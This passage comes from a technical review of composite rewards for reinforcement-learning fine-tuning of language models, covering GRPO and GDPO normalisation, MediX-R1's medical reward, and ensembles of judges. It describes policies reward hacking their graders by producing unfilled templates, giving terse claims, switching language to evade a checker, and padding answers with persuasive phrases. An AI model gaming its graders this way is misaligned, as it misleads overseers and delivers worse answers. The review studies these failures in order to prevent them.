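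Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested how much damage a small reward term can do. Agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and earned 10 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. Wang added a small reward for improvements in predicting what the agent would observe next, which could change an attempt's total by at most 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, this reward supplied most of the variation in their totals, and the policy learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened, which made its predictions perfect. With a four-billion-parameter model, the success rate fell to 1%, compared with 49.5% without the extra reward. Cutting the extra reward's weight to a tenth changed neither the size of the advantages nor the outcome.

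When Wang stopped dividing by the standard deviation, the success rate recovered to 51.6%. It was 39.6% when Wang kept the division but left out the groups in which every attempt failed.

MediX-R1 is a milder case. Wang's software normalised up to 200 steps together, which allowed advantages of 7 or more, while the largest possible advantage among MediX-R1's five answers is 2.0. An agent can also make its surroundings predictable by neglecting its task, but a wrong diagnosis doesn't make the image type easier to name. Even so, a small reward term can do harm without being exploitable. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random noise of the same variance, success still fell to 23.4%.

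### When every answer earns the term

The format reward had no influence in either group in the table because every answer earned it. Format rewards tend to reach this point early. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. After 100 steps of GRPO, the share of correctly formatted outputs had risen from 5% to 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 58% to 82% for a 3-billion-parameter model. In the paper's mathematics runs, a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens reached its maximum after about 100 of 500 steps.

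The tool-calling figures come from a separate benchmark, where about a fifth of the outputs still had the wrong format. So "early" doesn't mean that the term stops affecting training after 100 steps.

A saturated format reward still discourages format errors. Suppose five answers are all correct but one breaks the format. That answer earns 0.90 and the others earn 1.00 each, so after rescaling it gets −2.0 and each of the others gets +0.5. Rescaling exaggerates the reward for a correct tag when every answer in the group is wrong, but it also makes a small format reward an effective deterrent.

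### Merged advantages

Liu and colleagues describe a more general form of the problem. Suppose a task has two 0/1 rewards with equal weights, and the policy answers each question twice. If the first answer earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1. If the second earns both, the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives the answers advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (using the standard deviation that divides by one less than the number of answers), so earning two rewards has no more effect on training than earning one. Totals of 1 and 2 also give the same advantages.

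The paper calls this "reward collapse", but the name *merged advantages* avoids confusion with the score clustering that ARMed addresses.

The proposed remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization or GDPO, normalises each term before adding them:

A_i = w_1·z_1,i + w_2·z_2,i + …

Here z_k,i is answer i's score on term k after subtracting the group's mean for that term and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The two answers now get ∓0.71 when they differ on one reward and ∓1.41 when they differ on both. A final step normalises the advantages across the whole batch, so they don't grow as developers add terms. This step rescales every group by the same factor, so the second question still has twice the effect of the first.

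GDPO doesn't separate every combination of rewards. In one of the paper's examples, two answers earn only the first reward and a third earns only the second. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives all three zero advantage. With equal weights, GDPO does too, although the paper says its advantages would be non-zero. The normalised scores are +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15 on the first reward and the opposite on the second, so they cancel.

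GDPO would fix the problem in the all-wrong group because it applies the weights after normalisation. The answer with the right image type would get 0.045 × 2.0, or +0.09, before the batch step. If one answer in a group were correct and all five had the right tags, the correct one would get (0.5175 + 0.3375) × 2.0, or +1.71. A correct diagnosis would count 19 times as much as a correct image type, which matches the ratio of their weights.

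Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the mathematics runs, the model was rewarded for correctness and for staying within the 4,000-token limit. In the code runs, it was rewarded for the share of tests passed and for staying within a length limit, and some runs added a third reward for code that runs without errors. The mathematics figures in the table are averages over the paper's five mathematics test sets, and the code figures are averages over its four code test sets.

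| Task and model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Second measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% | correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% | correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics, 1.5B | 51.7% | 51.8% | 55.0% | too long | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 68.0% | 68.3% | 68.9% | too long | 0.9% | 0.2% |
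| Mathematics, 4B | 71.8% | 70.6% | 70.9% | too long | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Code, 7B, two rewards | 37.5% | 60.9% | 63.4% | too long | 12.3% | 12.1% |
| Code, 7B, three rewards | 37.5% | 61.9% | 62.0% | too long | 15.5% | 12.1% |

GDPO is ahead in every row, but often by less than a point. The tool-calling results are the most reliable because they average five runs. In mathematics, only the smallest model gained much accuracy. On AIME, the hardest test set, every model in the table scored below its untrained version with either method because the length limit had made answers shorter.

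All these experiments used rule-based rewards. Programs compared tool calls with the correct ones, matched final answers, counted tokens and ran code. The results therefore can't show how GDPO handles a judge's mistakes or a noisy similarity score.

Simply leaving out the division by the standard deviation worked well for Wang but badly here. The 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model never learned the format and scored 0% on it. The results probably differ because of the smaller reward term in each case. Here, correctness ranged from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so the format reward needed the amplification from the division to have much effect. Wang's smaller term was harmful, so training went better without amplifying it.

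### Can separate normalisation magnify noise?

*Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into programs, notes that terms with a large spread can dominate a summed reward, whatever weights the designer intended. GDPO removes this imbalance by dividing each term by its own spread. This helps when a term's small spread reflects real differences in quality, but it amplifies noise when the spread is mostly noise.

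In the invented group below, the reward is 0.6 times the judge's verdict plus 0.4 times the raw cosine similarity, without a cut-off. Four answers are correct, but one of them uses different words from the reference.

| Answer | Judge | Cosine | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three correct answers, usual wording | yes | 0.97 | +0.51 | +0.50 |
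| Correct answer, unusual wording | yes | 0.95 | +0.47 | −0.50 |
| Wrong answer | no | 0.97 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

A difference of 0.02 in cosine similarity hardly matters under GRPO. Under GDPO, it makes training discourage a correct answer that it would otherwise reinforce, and it halves the penalty for the wrong answer, whose wording is close to the reference. MediX-R1 is less exposed to this problem because its reward terms are all 0 or 1. Its similarity cut-off of 0.8 would give all five answers the same score, so the similarity term would have no effect. A graded judge or a raw similarity score would need either a cut-off or a minimum for the standard deviation that GDPO divides by.

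Experiments with GDPO-style normalisation, which normalises each reward separately, have given conflicting results. Wang tried it on the household agents and limited the prediction reward's contribution to its weight. The policy no longer collapsed, but the prediction reward still hurt performance. Two runs with it reached only 31.2% and 42.2%, compared with 49.5% for training without it.

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) reports four failed attempts to use a similar method on an agent that answers questions by searching. The agent's reward combined correctness and support from the retrieved text with penalties for cost, repeated searches and invalid actions. Verma blames correlations between the terms. Good searching raises both correctness and cost, so after normalisation the cost penalty can cancel much of the reward for being right.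 This is weak evidence against the method, since two of the four attempts have no measured score and a third ran out of memory. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a correction for correlated terms, but when added to GDPO, the correction multiplies all the advantages in a batch by the same factor, so it can't change which answers training favours.

The best result for separate normalisation with model-judged rewards comes from image captioning. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) scored captions on three graded terms: the share of their claims that a model could verify in the image, the share of a reference caption's content they covered, and the quality of the writing. On DCScore, a test of correctness and completeness, the untrained three-billion-parameter model scored 43.3. Training with the summed reward lowered this to 38.0, while separate normalisation raised it to 52.0. The three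 versions of the model ranked in the same order on two other captioning tests.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure of the summed reward to merged advantages. Caption lengths suggest that one term also dominated. Compared with before training, captions became 27% shorter with the summed reward and 55% longer with separate normalisation. A shorter caption makes fewer claims that could be wrong but covers less of the reference. Training may have favoured accuracy over coverage until GDPO gave the two terms comparable influence. The differences that GDPO amplified evidently carried useful information in this case.

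### Why policies go for the easiest term

GDPO doesn't stop a policy from learning to earn the easy reward first. In the mathematics runs, correctness fell early in training under both methods while the policy learned to keep its answers short. Liu and colleagues tried to protect correctness in a seven-billion-parameter model by lowering the weight of the length reward from 1, but weights of 0.75 and 0.5 had little effect on how often answers exceeded the length limit. On AIME, answers exceeded it clearly more often only at a weight of 0.25.

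Adding a length reward to a correctness reward can lead the policy to give up accuracy for shorter answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and staying within the length limit earns w. On a hard problem, the policy has a 40% chance of being right if it reasons at length and a 10% chance if it stays within the limit, so long answers earn 0.40 on average and short ones earn 0.10 + w. Short answers earn more when w is 1 (1.10), 0.75 (0.85) or 0.5 (0.60), but less when w is 0.25 (0.35). Long reasoning is favored only when w is smaller than the gain in accuracy, which on most problems is much less than the 30 points here.

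The easy term also has an advantage because its updates are more consistent. Stopping early earns the length reward on every problem, so each problem pushes the policy the same way, whereas correctness depends on different knowledge each time.

A better remedy is to pay the easy reward only when the answer also meets the hard requirement. In the example, a short answer then earns the length reward only if it is correct, so with w at 1 it averages 0.10 × 2, or 0.20. Long reasoning still earns 0.40, and the policy no longer gains by giving up. Liu and colleagues tested this condition with the same seven-billion-parameter model. These are the results on AIME:

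| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Accuracy rose with both methods, but both also produced more long answers. AIME has only 30 problems, so GDPO's lead of 2.3 points over the untrained model amounts to less than one problem. Across all five test sets, the condition raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.9% to 70.3% and left GRPO's unchanged at 68.3%. It also made the weights more useful, since lowering the length weight now steadily relaxed the limit.

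Verma's search agent was trained without such a condition. By step 1,000 its training reward had reached about 0.50, while the share of test questions it answered exactly right had dropped from about 27% to 20%. The agent had learned to search and to give answers that looked well supported, which was easier than being right. Training broke down at step 1,302, and doubling the maximum length did not prevent a second breakdown.

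Verma then multiplied the four extra terms by f/(1 + e^(−f)), where f is the word overlap between the answer and the reference. This factor is 0 with no overlap, 0.31 at half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect match. After this change, the policy stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. Verma argues that the factor must be smooth to keep the reward differentiable, but GRPO doesn't require this because it uses only the reward's value. The smooth factor's practical benefit is that partly correct answers can still get some reward from the other terms. Verma warns that if almost every answer scores zero on correctness, the factor switches the extra terms off and the policy learns nothing from them.

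### Should format and image type depend on correctness?

MediX-R1's code computes its four reward terms independently, and the team did not test a conditional version. Making the modality reward conditional looks worthwhile. If the code added the 0.045 only when the judge accepted the answer, every answer in the all-wrong group would score 0.10 and the group would have no effect on training. The policy would still learn the tags from groups with correct answers, because a correct answer would score 1.00 with the right tag and 0.955 with the wrong one.

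The drawback is that the policy would get no practice at naming image types on questions it can't answer. This could matter for a rare type such as mammography. The condition would also depend on the judge's accuracy, because an unfilled template that the judge wrongly accepted would earn the modality reward too.

The format reward is a different case because the code cannot grade an answer properly unless it is in the right format. Early in training, when correct answers are rare, an unconditional format reward can teach the policy to use the tags even from groups in which every answer is wrong. If the reward depended on correctness, it would provide no training signal from those groups.

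The opposite condition, rewarding content only when the format is right, can reinforce wrong answers and slow learning. In the earlier blood-flow example, the correct answer with an extra sentence after the answer block had an advantage of +0.86. Under a strict format condition, its reward would be 0 and its advantage would be −1.28. The group's mean reward would also fall, and the advantage of the wrong answer "High perfusion" would rise from −0.51 to +0.07, so training would slightly reinforce it. A policy that rarely produced the format would also learn slowly. If 5% of its outputs were well formed, like those of the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, only about 23% of groups of five would contain at least one well-formed output. A small unconditional format reward avoids both problems.

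A reward can also be conditional on something other than correctness, such as length. Ye and colleagues gave their writing-quality reward only to captions between half and twice as long as the reference. The lower limit was essential. In a run with only an upper limit, set at three times the reference length, captions became about 40% shorter and DCScore fell to 39.4, below the untrained model's score.

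### A medical checker with too little signal, and one with too much

Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, used a conditional design for medical questions. Their policy, based on Qwen2.5-7B, searched medical literature and wrote an answer of a few sentences. A checker split the answer into claims and labelled each one as supported by the retrieved text, contradicted by it or neutral. The reward was

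R = r_base·(1 + φ) + P.

Here r_base measures agreement with a reference answer, and P is a penalty for missing tags or very short answers. The score φ is the average of the checker's labels, weighted by its confidence, where a supported claim counts +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5. Full support therefore doubles the base reward.

One checker was Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model that gave each claim the label it considered most probable. It labelled over 97% of claims neutral, so φ was close to 0 for every answer and the checker gave the policy no gradient. A version of the same model had scored 81% on an ordinary test of such labels. The failure was partly due to the surrounding software, which had cut the retrieved passages to 256 tokens. With 768 tokens, the share of claims labelled supported rose from 0% to 36%.

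GPT-4o-mini gave a much stronger signal, and the policy exploited it. Average answers shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because an answer with fewer claims gives the checker less to contradict. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model replied, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker approved this single claim. A penalty for short answers brought the average back up to 216 characters, but the policy then stopped searching on 98% of questions. A bonus for searching fixed this but made the answers shorter again. In a later set-up that limited the number of searches, the policy switched to Chinese, which the English-language checker handled badly. Halving the checker's weight did not restore answer quality.

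The formula was meant to prevent the policy from replacing correctness with the checker's approval. But r_base also included a length score, which reached its maximum at 80 characters. References were over 500 characters, so exact matches must have been very rare, and the untrained model's word overlap with them was only about 0.19. With an overlap of 0.2 and no exact match, the published weights give a base reward of 0.22, of which 0.17 comes from length. So a short answer could earn most of the usual base reward without being correct, and the checker could then double it.

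Ji and colleagues recommend a third checker, a small classifier trained on clinical text, which labelled 54% of claims as supported and did not trigger these shortcuts. Its advantage in answer quality is unproven. The model trained with it had a BERTScore of 0.600, compared with 0.591 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.599 for the checker that gave almost no signal. Each figure comes from a single training run. The untrained model scored 0.538, so training with the checker that gave almost no signal produced nearly the same improvement.

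## What does combining the signals gain over using one?

A composite reward takes more computing and more design choices than a judge alone, so it ought to produce a better model. To test this, Mullappilly and colleagues trained five versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-VL, each with a different reward. Every reward gave format a weight of 0.10, while the terms making up the other 0.90 varied. The researchers scored each version from 0 to 1 on 17 medical benchmarks, 11 text-only and six with images.

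| Reward, besides format | Text benchmarks | Image benchmarks | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.675 | 0.376 | 0.570 |
| String matching | 0.660 | 0.382 | 0.562 |
| Similarity | 0.640 | 0.409 | 0.558 |
| Judge | 0.666 | 0.400 | 0.572 |
| Judge and similarity | 0.686 | 0.410 | 0.589 |
| Judge, similarity and image type | 0.687 | 0.431 | 0.597 |

Training with string matching or similarity alone left the model worse overall than before, and the judge alone raised the average by only 0.002. Every reward improved scores on image questions, but on text questions each single signal lowered them and only the combined rewards raised them. All the training questions included images, so the changes on text questions are a side effect of training. They weigh heavily in the overall average because 11 of the 17 benchmarks are text benchmarks.

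Adding the similarity reward to the judge raised the score by 0.020 on text questions and 0.010 on image questions, though on image questions similarity alone (0.409) did about as well as the two together (0.410). Adding the modality reward raised the score by 0.001 on text and 0.021 on images, which makes sense because a text question has no image type to name. Mullappilly and colleagues didn't count how many correct paraphrases the judge rejected but the similarity reward credited.

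### How much of the gain could be chance?

The modality reward's overall gain of 0.008 is smaller than the 0.010 gap between the best and worst ways of splitting the weight between judge and similarity. Repeated training would show whether differences this small exceed random variation, but Mullappilly and colleagues report no repeated training runs, and their settings list a single random seed. They averaged three runs that differed by only 0.002, but those runs repeated the test on a finished model, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

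The results for EAPO, the system for Chinese patients' questions, give a rough idea of the noise. Zeng and colleagues list plain GRPO twice, once as a baseline and once as the equal-weights setting of another method. The two entries should match, but they average 0.655 and 0.648 on urology questions, and 0.503 and 0.508 on general medical dialogues. MediX-R1 uses different measures, so the comparison is loose, but its gap of 0.008 between two single runs is still weak evidence.

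The evidence for combining judge and similarity is stronger, because it comes from three training runs, one for each weight split. All three beat the judge alone, which scored 0.572, and the lowest of them scored 0.579. The ablation table shows only the best split, which the researchers picked on the same benchmarks, so its lead of 0.017 is probably inflated. The average lead across the three splits is 0.011.

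The modality reward was tested in only one run. Its gain appears on the image benchmarks, as it should, but the 0.021 gain there could be due to chance. For comparison, the difference between the best and worst weight splits would be 0.028 on the six image benchmarks if it came entirely from them.

### Other base models and training algorithms

Mullappilly and colleagues also applied the full composite reward to four other base models, and trained Qwen2.5-VL with two variants of GRPO.

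| Base model and algorithm | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.410 | 0.432 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.529 | 0.554 | 0.025 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.666 | 0.688 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.698 | 0.736 | 0.038 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GRPO | 0.570 | 0.597 | 0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, GSPO | 0.570 | 0.600 | 0.030 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, DAPO | 0.570 | 0.610 | 0.040 |

All seven comparisons show a gain, which is unlikely to be chance, so training with the composite reward does improve these models. But each row compares a trained model with the same model before that training. Nobody trained Qwen3-VL-8B with the judge alone, so the only evidence that several signals work better than one comes from Qwen2.5-VL. On that model, switching from GRPO to DAPO gained 0.013, about as much as adding the similarity signal to the judge.

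### EAPO has no test of its terms

Zeng and colleagues never trained EAPO with a term of its composite reward removed, so their work doesn't provide a second ablation. They studied how strongly training should respond to answers above and below the group's average reward. EAPO multiplies the advantages of above-average answers by a weight that falls as the policy's outputs become less varied, so that training doesn't settle too early on a few stock replies.

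On the urology questions, EAPO averaged 0.664, against 0.655 for plain GRPO. A fixed weight of 0.2 did better, at 0.672. The main advantage of EAPO's adaptive weight is that it needs less tuning. Its ROUGE-L score varied by 0.011 across three starting weights, compared with 0.074 for fixed weights. These averages come from ROUGE-L and the reranker, the same similarity measures used in the reward, so they don't show that the advice became more accurate.

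A combined score can hide a gain on one signal that is offset by losses on others. In one experiment on the general medical dialogues, Zeng and colleagues trained a version only on above-average answers. Its judge score was higher than plain GRPO's (0.783 versus 0.649), but its ROUGE-L was lower (0.147 versus 0.186), as was its reranker score (0.688 versus 0.783). The average of the three was 0.539 for both versions.

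### What the doctors and the other judges add

Five doctors compared four vision-language models: MediX-R1, Llama 3.2 Vision, MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-Vision. For each question, they read the reference answer and the models' answers, labelled A to D, and chose the best of the four. They chose MediX-R1 in 72.7% of cases, Llama in 13.6%, MedGemma in 9.2% and HuatuoGPT in 4.5%.

Mullappilly and colleagues don't report how many cases the doctors saw. The exact percentages in their human evaluation all fit a total of 66 choices to within a tenth of a point, which would mean a split of 48, 9, 6 and 3. If those 66 choices were independent, the 95% interval for MediX-R1's share of the choices would run from about 62% to 83%, far above the 25% expected if the models were equally good.

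The reviewers agreed 63% of the time, but two people choosing independently with these same overall preferences would agree 56% of the time. If the 63% is a plain share of matching choices, the doctors agreed that MediX-R1 was usually best but agreed little about which cases were exceptions. The instructions also told them to consider the reasoning, which favours a model trained to write it out. The rival models differ from MediX-R1 in base model and training data as well as in reward, so the study supports the finished system but doesn't show that the composite reward is responsible for its advantage.

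Replacing the Qwen3 model that scores the benchmarks with GPT-5.1 or GPT-5 mini changed the results by at most 0.005. This rules out the worry that the policy learned a trick that works only on Qwen models. If it had used such a trick in 5% of its answers, the GPT judges would have lowered its score by about 0.05. This check would not detect a trick that works on both model families.

A more direct test is to look for reward hacking itself. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model that had no part in training, to label each answer as hacking or not. Hacking included ignoring the question, refusing needlessly and falling back on a short template. The model also scored each answer from 0 to 10 beside one from a version trained by imitation. Counting hacked answers in this way for each of MediX-R1's five rewards would show whether the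 combined rewards produce fewer of them, which an accuracy score can't show.

### Does a sum stop a policy from fooling one term?

Mullappilly and colleagues argue that the composite reward also reduces reward hacking. They list it first among five safeguards. The others are the filters on the similarity reward, the modality reward, structural limits (the format reward, GRPO's comparison within groups and a KL penalty with β = 0.01), and choosing the weights in stages.

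Most of these measures do nothing about the unfilled template that the judge accepted for "Lung". The filters apply only to the similarity reward, and the template can have the right tags. GRPO's comparison within groups can even magnify the exploit. Only the sum itself helps, because a template that the similarity test rejects gets 0.6625 instead of the 1.00 it would get from a judge-only reward.

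How much this helps depends on the rest of the group. Suppose a group has five well-formatted answers: "Lung", the template and three plainly wrong ones. With the judge as the only content term, "Lung" and the template both get an advantage of +1.22. With the composite reward, "Lung" gets +1.65 and the template +0.69. Training still reinforces the template, but less than the right answer. If no answer in the group is right, the template gets +2.0 under either reward, so the composite gives no protection.

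A stricter rule would reward content only when the answer passes both the judge and the similarity test. When both scores are 0 or 1, this is the same as taking their minimum. The table is for answers with the right format and image tag, which together add 0.145 to the reward.

| Answer | Judge | Similarity | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the reference's words | yes | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
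| Unfilled template | yes | no | 0.6625 | 0.145 |
| Correct, in unusual words | yes | no | 0.6625 | 0.145 |
| Correct, but the judge doesn't know the synonym | no | yes | 0.4825 | 0.145 |
| Wrong, but close to the reference in wording | no | yes | 0.4825 | 0.145 |
| Wrong and unrelated | no | no | 0.145 | 0.145 |

Taking the minimum gives the template no reward for its content, but it also treats every unusual wording as an error. In the table, the template and the correct answer in unusual words get the same two verdicts, so no formula can tell them apart without another source of information.

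Suppose the judge accepts 5% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, while the similarity test accepts 10% and 60%. If their errors are independent, requiring both to approve accepts only 0.5% of wrong answers, but also only 54% of right ones. Requiring just one to approve accepts 14.5% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. Adding the two signals falls between these rules, giving full reward when both approve and partial reward when only one does. But training pushes the policy toward wrong answers that pass, so error rates measured beforehand soon stop applying.

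A narrower gate checks for a specific fault and cancels or reduces the whole reward when it finds one. A rule against square brackets in the answer would catch this template while penalizing almost no correct answers. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a similar design for medical multiple-choice questions, with a reward for the right answer in the right format, a penalty for giving the answer away inside the reasoning, and a penalty for broken structure. Such rules only cover known exploits, and the policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments soon found others.

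A third choice is to leave disputed answers out of training. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), pairs of language models graded answers to health questions. Averaging two judges' grades did not beat using the better judge alone, but dropping the answers they disagreed on most beat it slightly. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini as judges, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, rose from 0.372 to 0.412, compared with 0.400 for the best single judge.

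If applied to MediX-R1, this rule would drop both the template and the correct answer in unusual words, so training would not reward the template or punish the correct answer. The rule therefore suits the problem better than taking the minimum of the two signals. However, it would not encourage the policy to use unusual wordings, and it can't help when both signals make the same mistake.

### What the stability curves show

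Mullappilly and colleagues support their claim with a graph of "overall validation reward" during training. The runs that use only the judge or only similarity fluctuate and show signs of reward hacking. Combining the two steadies the curve, and the full composite gives the smoothest curve and the highest final reward.

These curves are hard to compare if, as seems likely, the graph plots each run by its own reward. A weighted sum is steadier simply because each signal counts for only part of it. If the other terms stayed the same, a rise of ten percentage points in the judge's acceptance rate between two checks would raise the judge-only reward by 0.09 but the composite by only 0.052. The final heights aren't comparable either, because the composite includes a term for the image tag that the others lack. Most importantly, a smooth, rising reward doesn't prove that the policy is behaving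 well, because over-optimisation can produce one too.

The ablation can't establish what combining the signals gains, because the researchers compared all the reward designs using checkpoints from "before reward hacking". This favors the single signals, since their scores leave out any later collapse. The table also doesn't show how bad the collapse was or whether the composite prevented one. The researchers don't report the step at which they stopped each run or how they chose it. If the single-signal runs broke down early, their checkpoints had less training, and part of the composite's lead may come from training for longer. That would be a real benefit of stability, but a different one from having a more accurate reward.

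The MediX-R1 runs also lasted only 200 steps, or about two passes through the training data. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the reward surged only after about 450 iterations. The single-signal runs in MediX-R1 reportedly went wrong within the 200 steps and the composite run didn't, which suggests that combining signals at least delays hacking. Testing whether it prevents hacking would take a longer run, with an independent measure of correctness plotted beside the reward.

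### Lessons from reward-model ensembles

Researchers had already studied the benefits of several imperfect scorers, mostly with reward models trained on comparisons between answers. The background is Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. Besides their law for reinforcement learning, they found one for best-of-n selection, in which the software samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d again the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true reward follows

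R = d(α − β·d),

with its own values of α and β, so it peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data both gave better true reward. The effect of reward-model size followed a smooth trend, while the effect of data was less regular.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what happens if a reward model's only fault is random noise. If the true reward and the noise are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero, the expected true reward of an answer is its score multiplied by

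V_true / (V_true + V_noise),

where the V's are variances. When the two variances are equal, half of any gain in score is real. Averaging four scorers with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter, and the real share rises to 80%. In this model the true reward never falls as the score rises. It did fall in the experiments, so noise of this kind can't be the whole problem.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used almost the same set-up with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They compared the mean of the five scores with the minimum, and with the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the models. They point out that a single model overrating an answer still raises the mean,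 but the minimum is too high only if all five overrate it.

In best-of-n selection with noisy labels, the mean led to over-optimisation, but the minimum and the disagreement penalty didn't. Over 3,000 steps of PPO, the minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without visibly hurting performance. With a single reward model, preventing over-optimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, twenty times as large, and the resulting policy was clearly worse.

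Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less encouraging conclusion using real human preferences. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members shared it. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the larger evaluator model preferred the selected summary to the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared its pretraining, and 90% with one that didn't. Taking the mean of the ensemble's scores was usually the best way to combine them or close to it, while taking the minimum did worse overall.

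The ensembles still failed to prevent some unwanted changes in the policies' outputs. Policies trained for helpfulness wrote about half their answers as lists, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Policies trained for summary quality came to write summaries twice as long, and those trained for factual accuracy came to write short summaries that left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble scored these changes highly, so no way of combining their scores could have caught them.

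The two studies disagree about the minimum, probably because their reward models made different kinds of errors. Much of the error in Coste and colleagues' noisy experiments came from random label flips, which affect each ensemble member a little differently, and a minimum exploits such differences. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models shared errors. The summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, for example, but training against any member of the ensemble made summaries much longer. If the similarity test rejects the template that the judge accepts, a minimum can correct the judge's error. A wrong reference answer is a shared error, since both terms compare the policy's answer with it.

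These ensembles combined several estimates of one quality, whereas a composite reward adds up different qualities. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of over-optimisation in composite rewards. Each component has a point beyond which raising it further stops being useful, and correlation between the components strongly affects where those points lie. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed weights with constraints, adjusting each component's weight during training to keep the component within its useful range. MediX-R1's cosine cut-off is a cruder version of this idea, because an answer gains nothing by moving closer to the reference than 0.8. But it limits each answer separately, and the component's weight stays the same however often the policy's answers reach the cut-off.

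### Why extra judges add less than expected

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on the effect of shared errors. If J judges have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as that of

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)·ρ)

independent judges. With ρ at 0.5, four judges are worth 1.6, and no number of judges is worth more than 2. When Afrin and Shihab measured real reward models, a panel of four was worth about 1.5.

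They also prove that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If every judge overrates the same answer by the same amount, the scores are the same as they would be if the answer were better. Disagreement reveals only the errors that the judges don't share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports a compatible result for training, where the policy converges on whatever the average scorer prefers, including its biases, as the ensemble grows.

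Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose the best of 32 solutions to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. The best single judge picked a correct solution for 7.5% of the problems. Using the judges' mean score raised this to 10.0%, and using their minimum score raised it to 10.8%, a difference of one problem between the two methods. Averaged over all possible panels, five judges beat one by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. This is a mild test because the model that wrote the solutions was very weak and selecting from a fixed set puts less pressure on judges than training does.

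Training is a harder test for an ensemble. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on similar problems without showing the evaluators the answers. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator would output "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy was its own evaluator, accuracy rose above 90% but collapsed much later, while the reward kept climbing. The solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

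Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the policy's own verdict with those of three models from other developers. The reward curve became noticeably smoother, but the same late collapse followed, because the policy had learned wording that most of the evaluators approved. This result is the clearest reason not to infer too much from MediX-R1's smooth curve, although MediX-R1's judge has a reference answer and these evaluators had none.

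Giving the evaluator a small share of the true answers helped more than adding three extra opinions. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had the true answer for 10% of the questions, and slipped only slightly with 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness. The logarithm may matter too. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.99 adds about 0.1 to the policy's reward, while a firm rejection at 0.0001 subtracts about 9, which can offset small gains on a hundred other questions. MediX-R1's yes-or-no judge has no such imbalance, so 1% might not be enough there. An exact check on the one-word answers in its training data could play the same role as the known answers, but nobody has tried this.

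### When sound terms add up to a bad reward

Combining rewards can also do harm when none of them has a flaw to exploit. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had switched to short, correctly formatted but wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. Once such answers fill most groups, correct ones become too rare for the policy to learn from.

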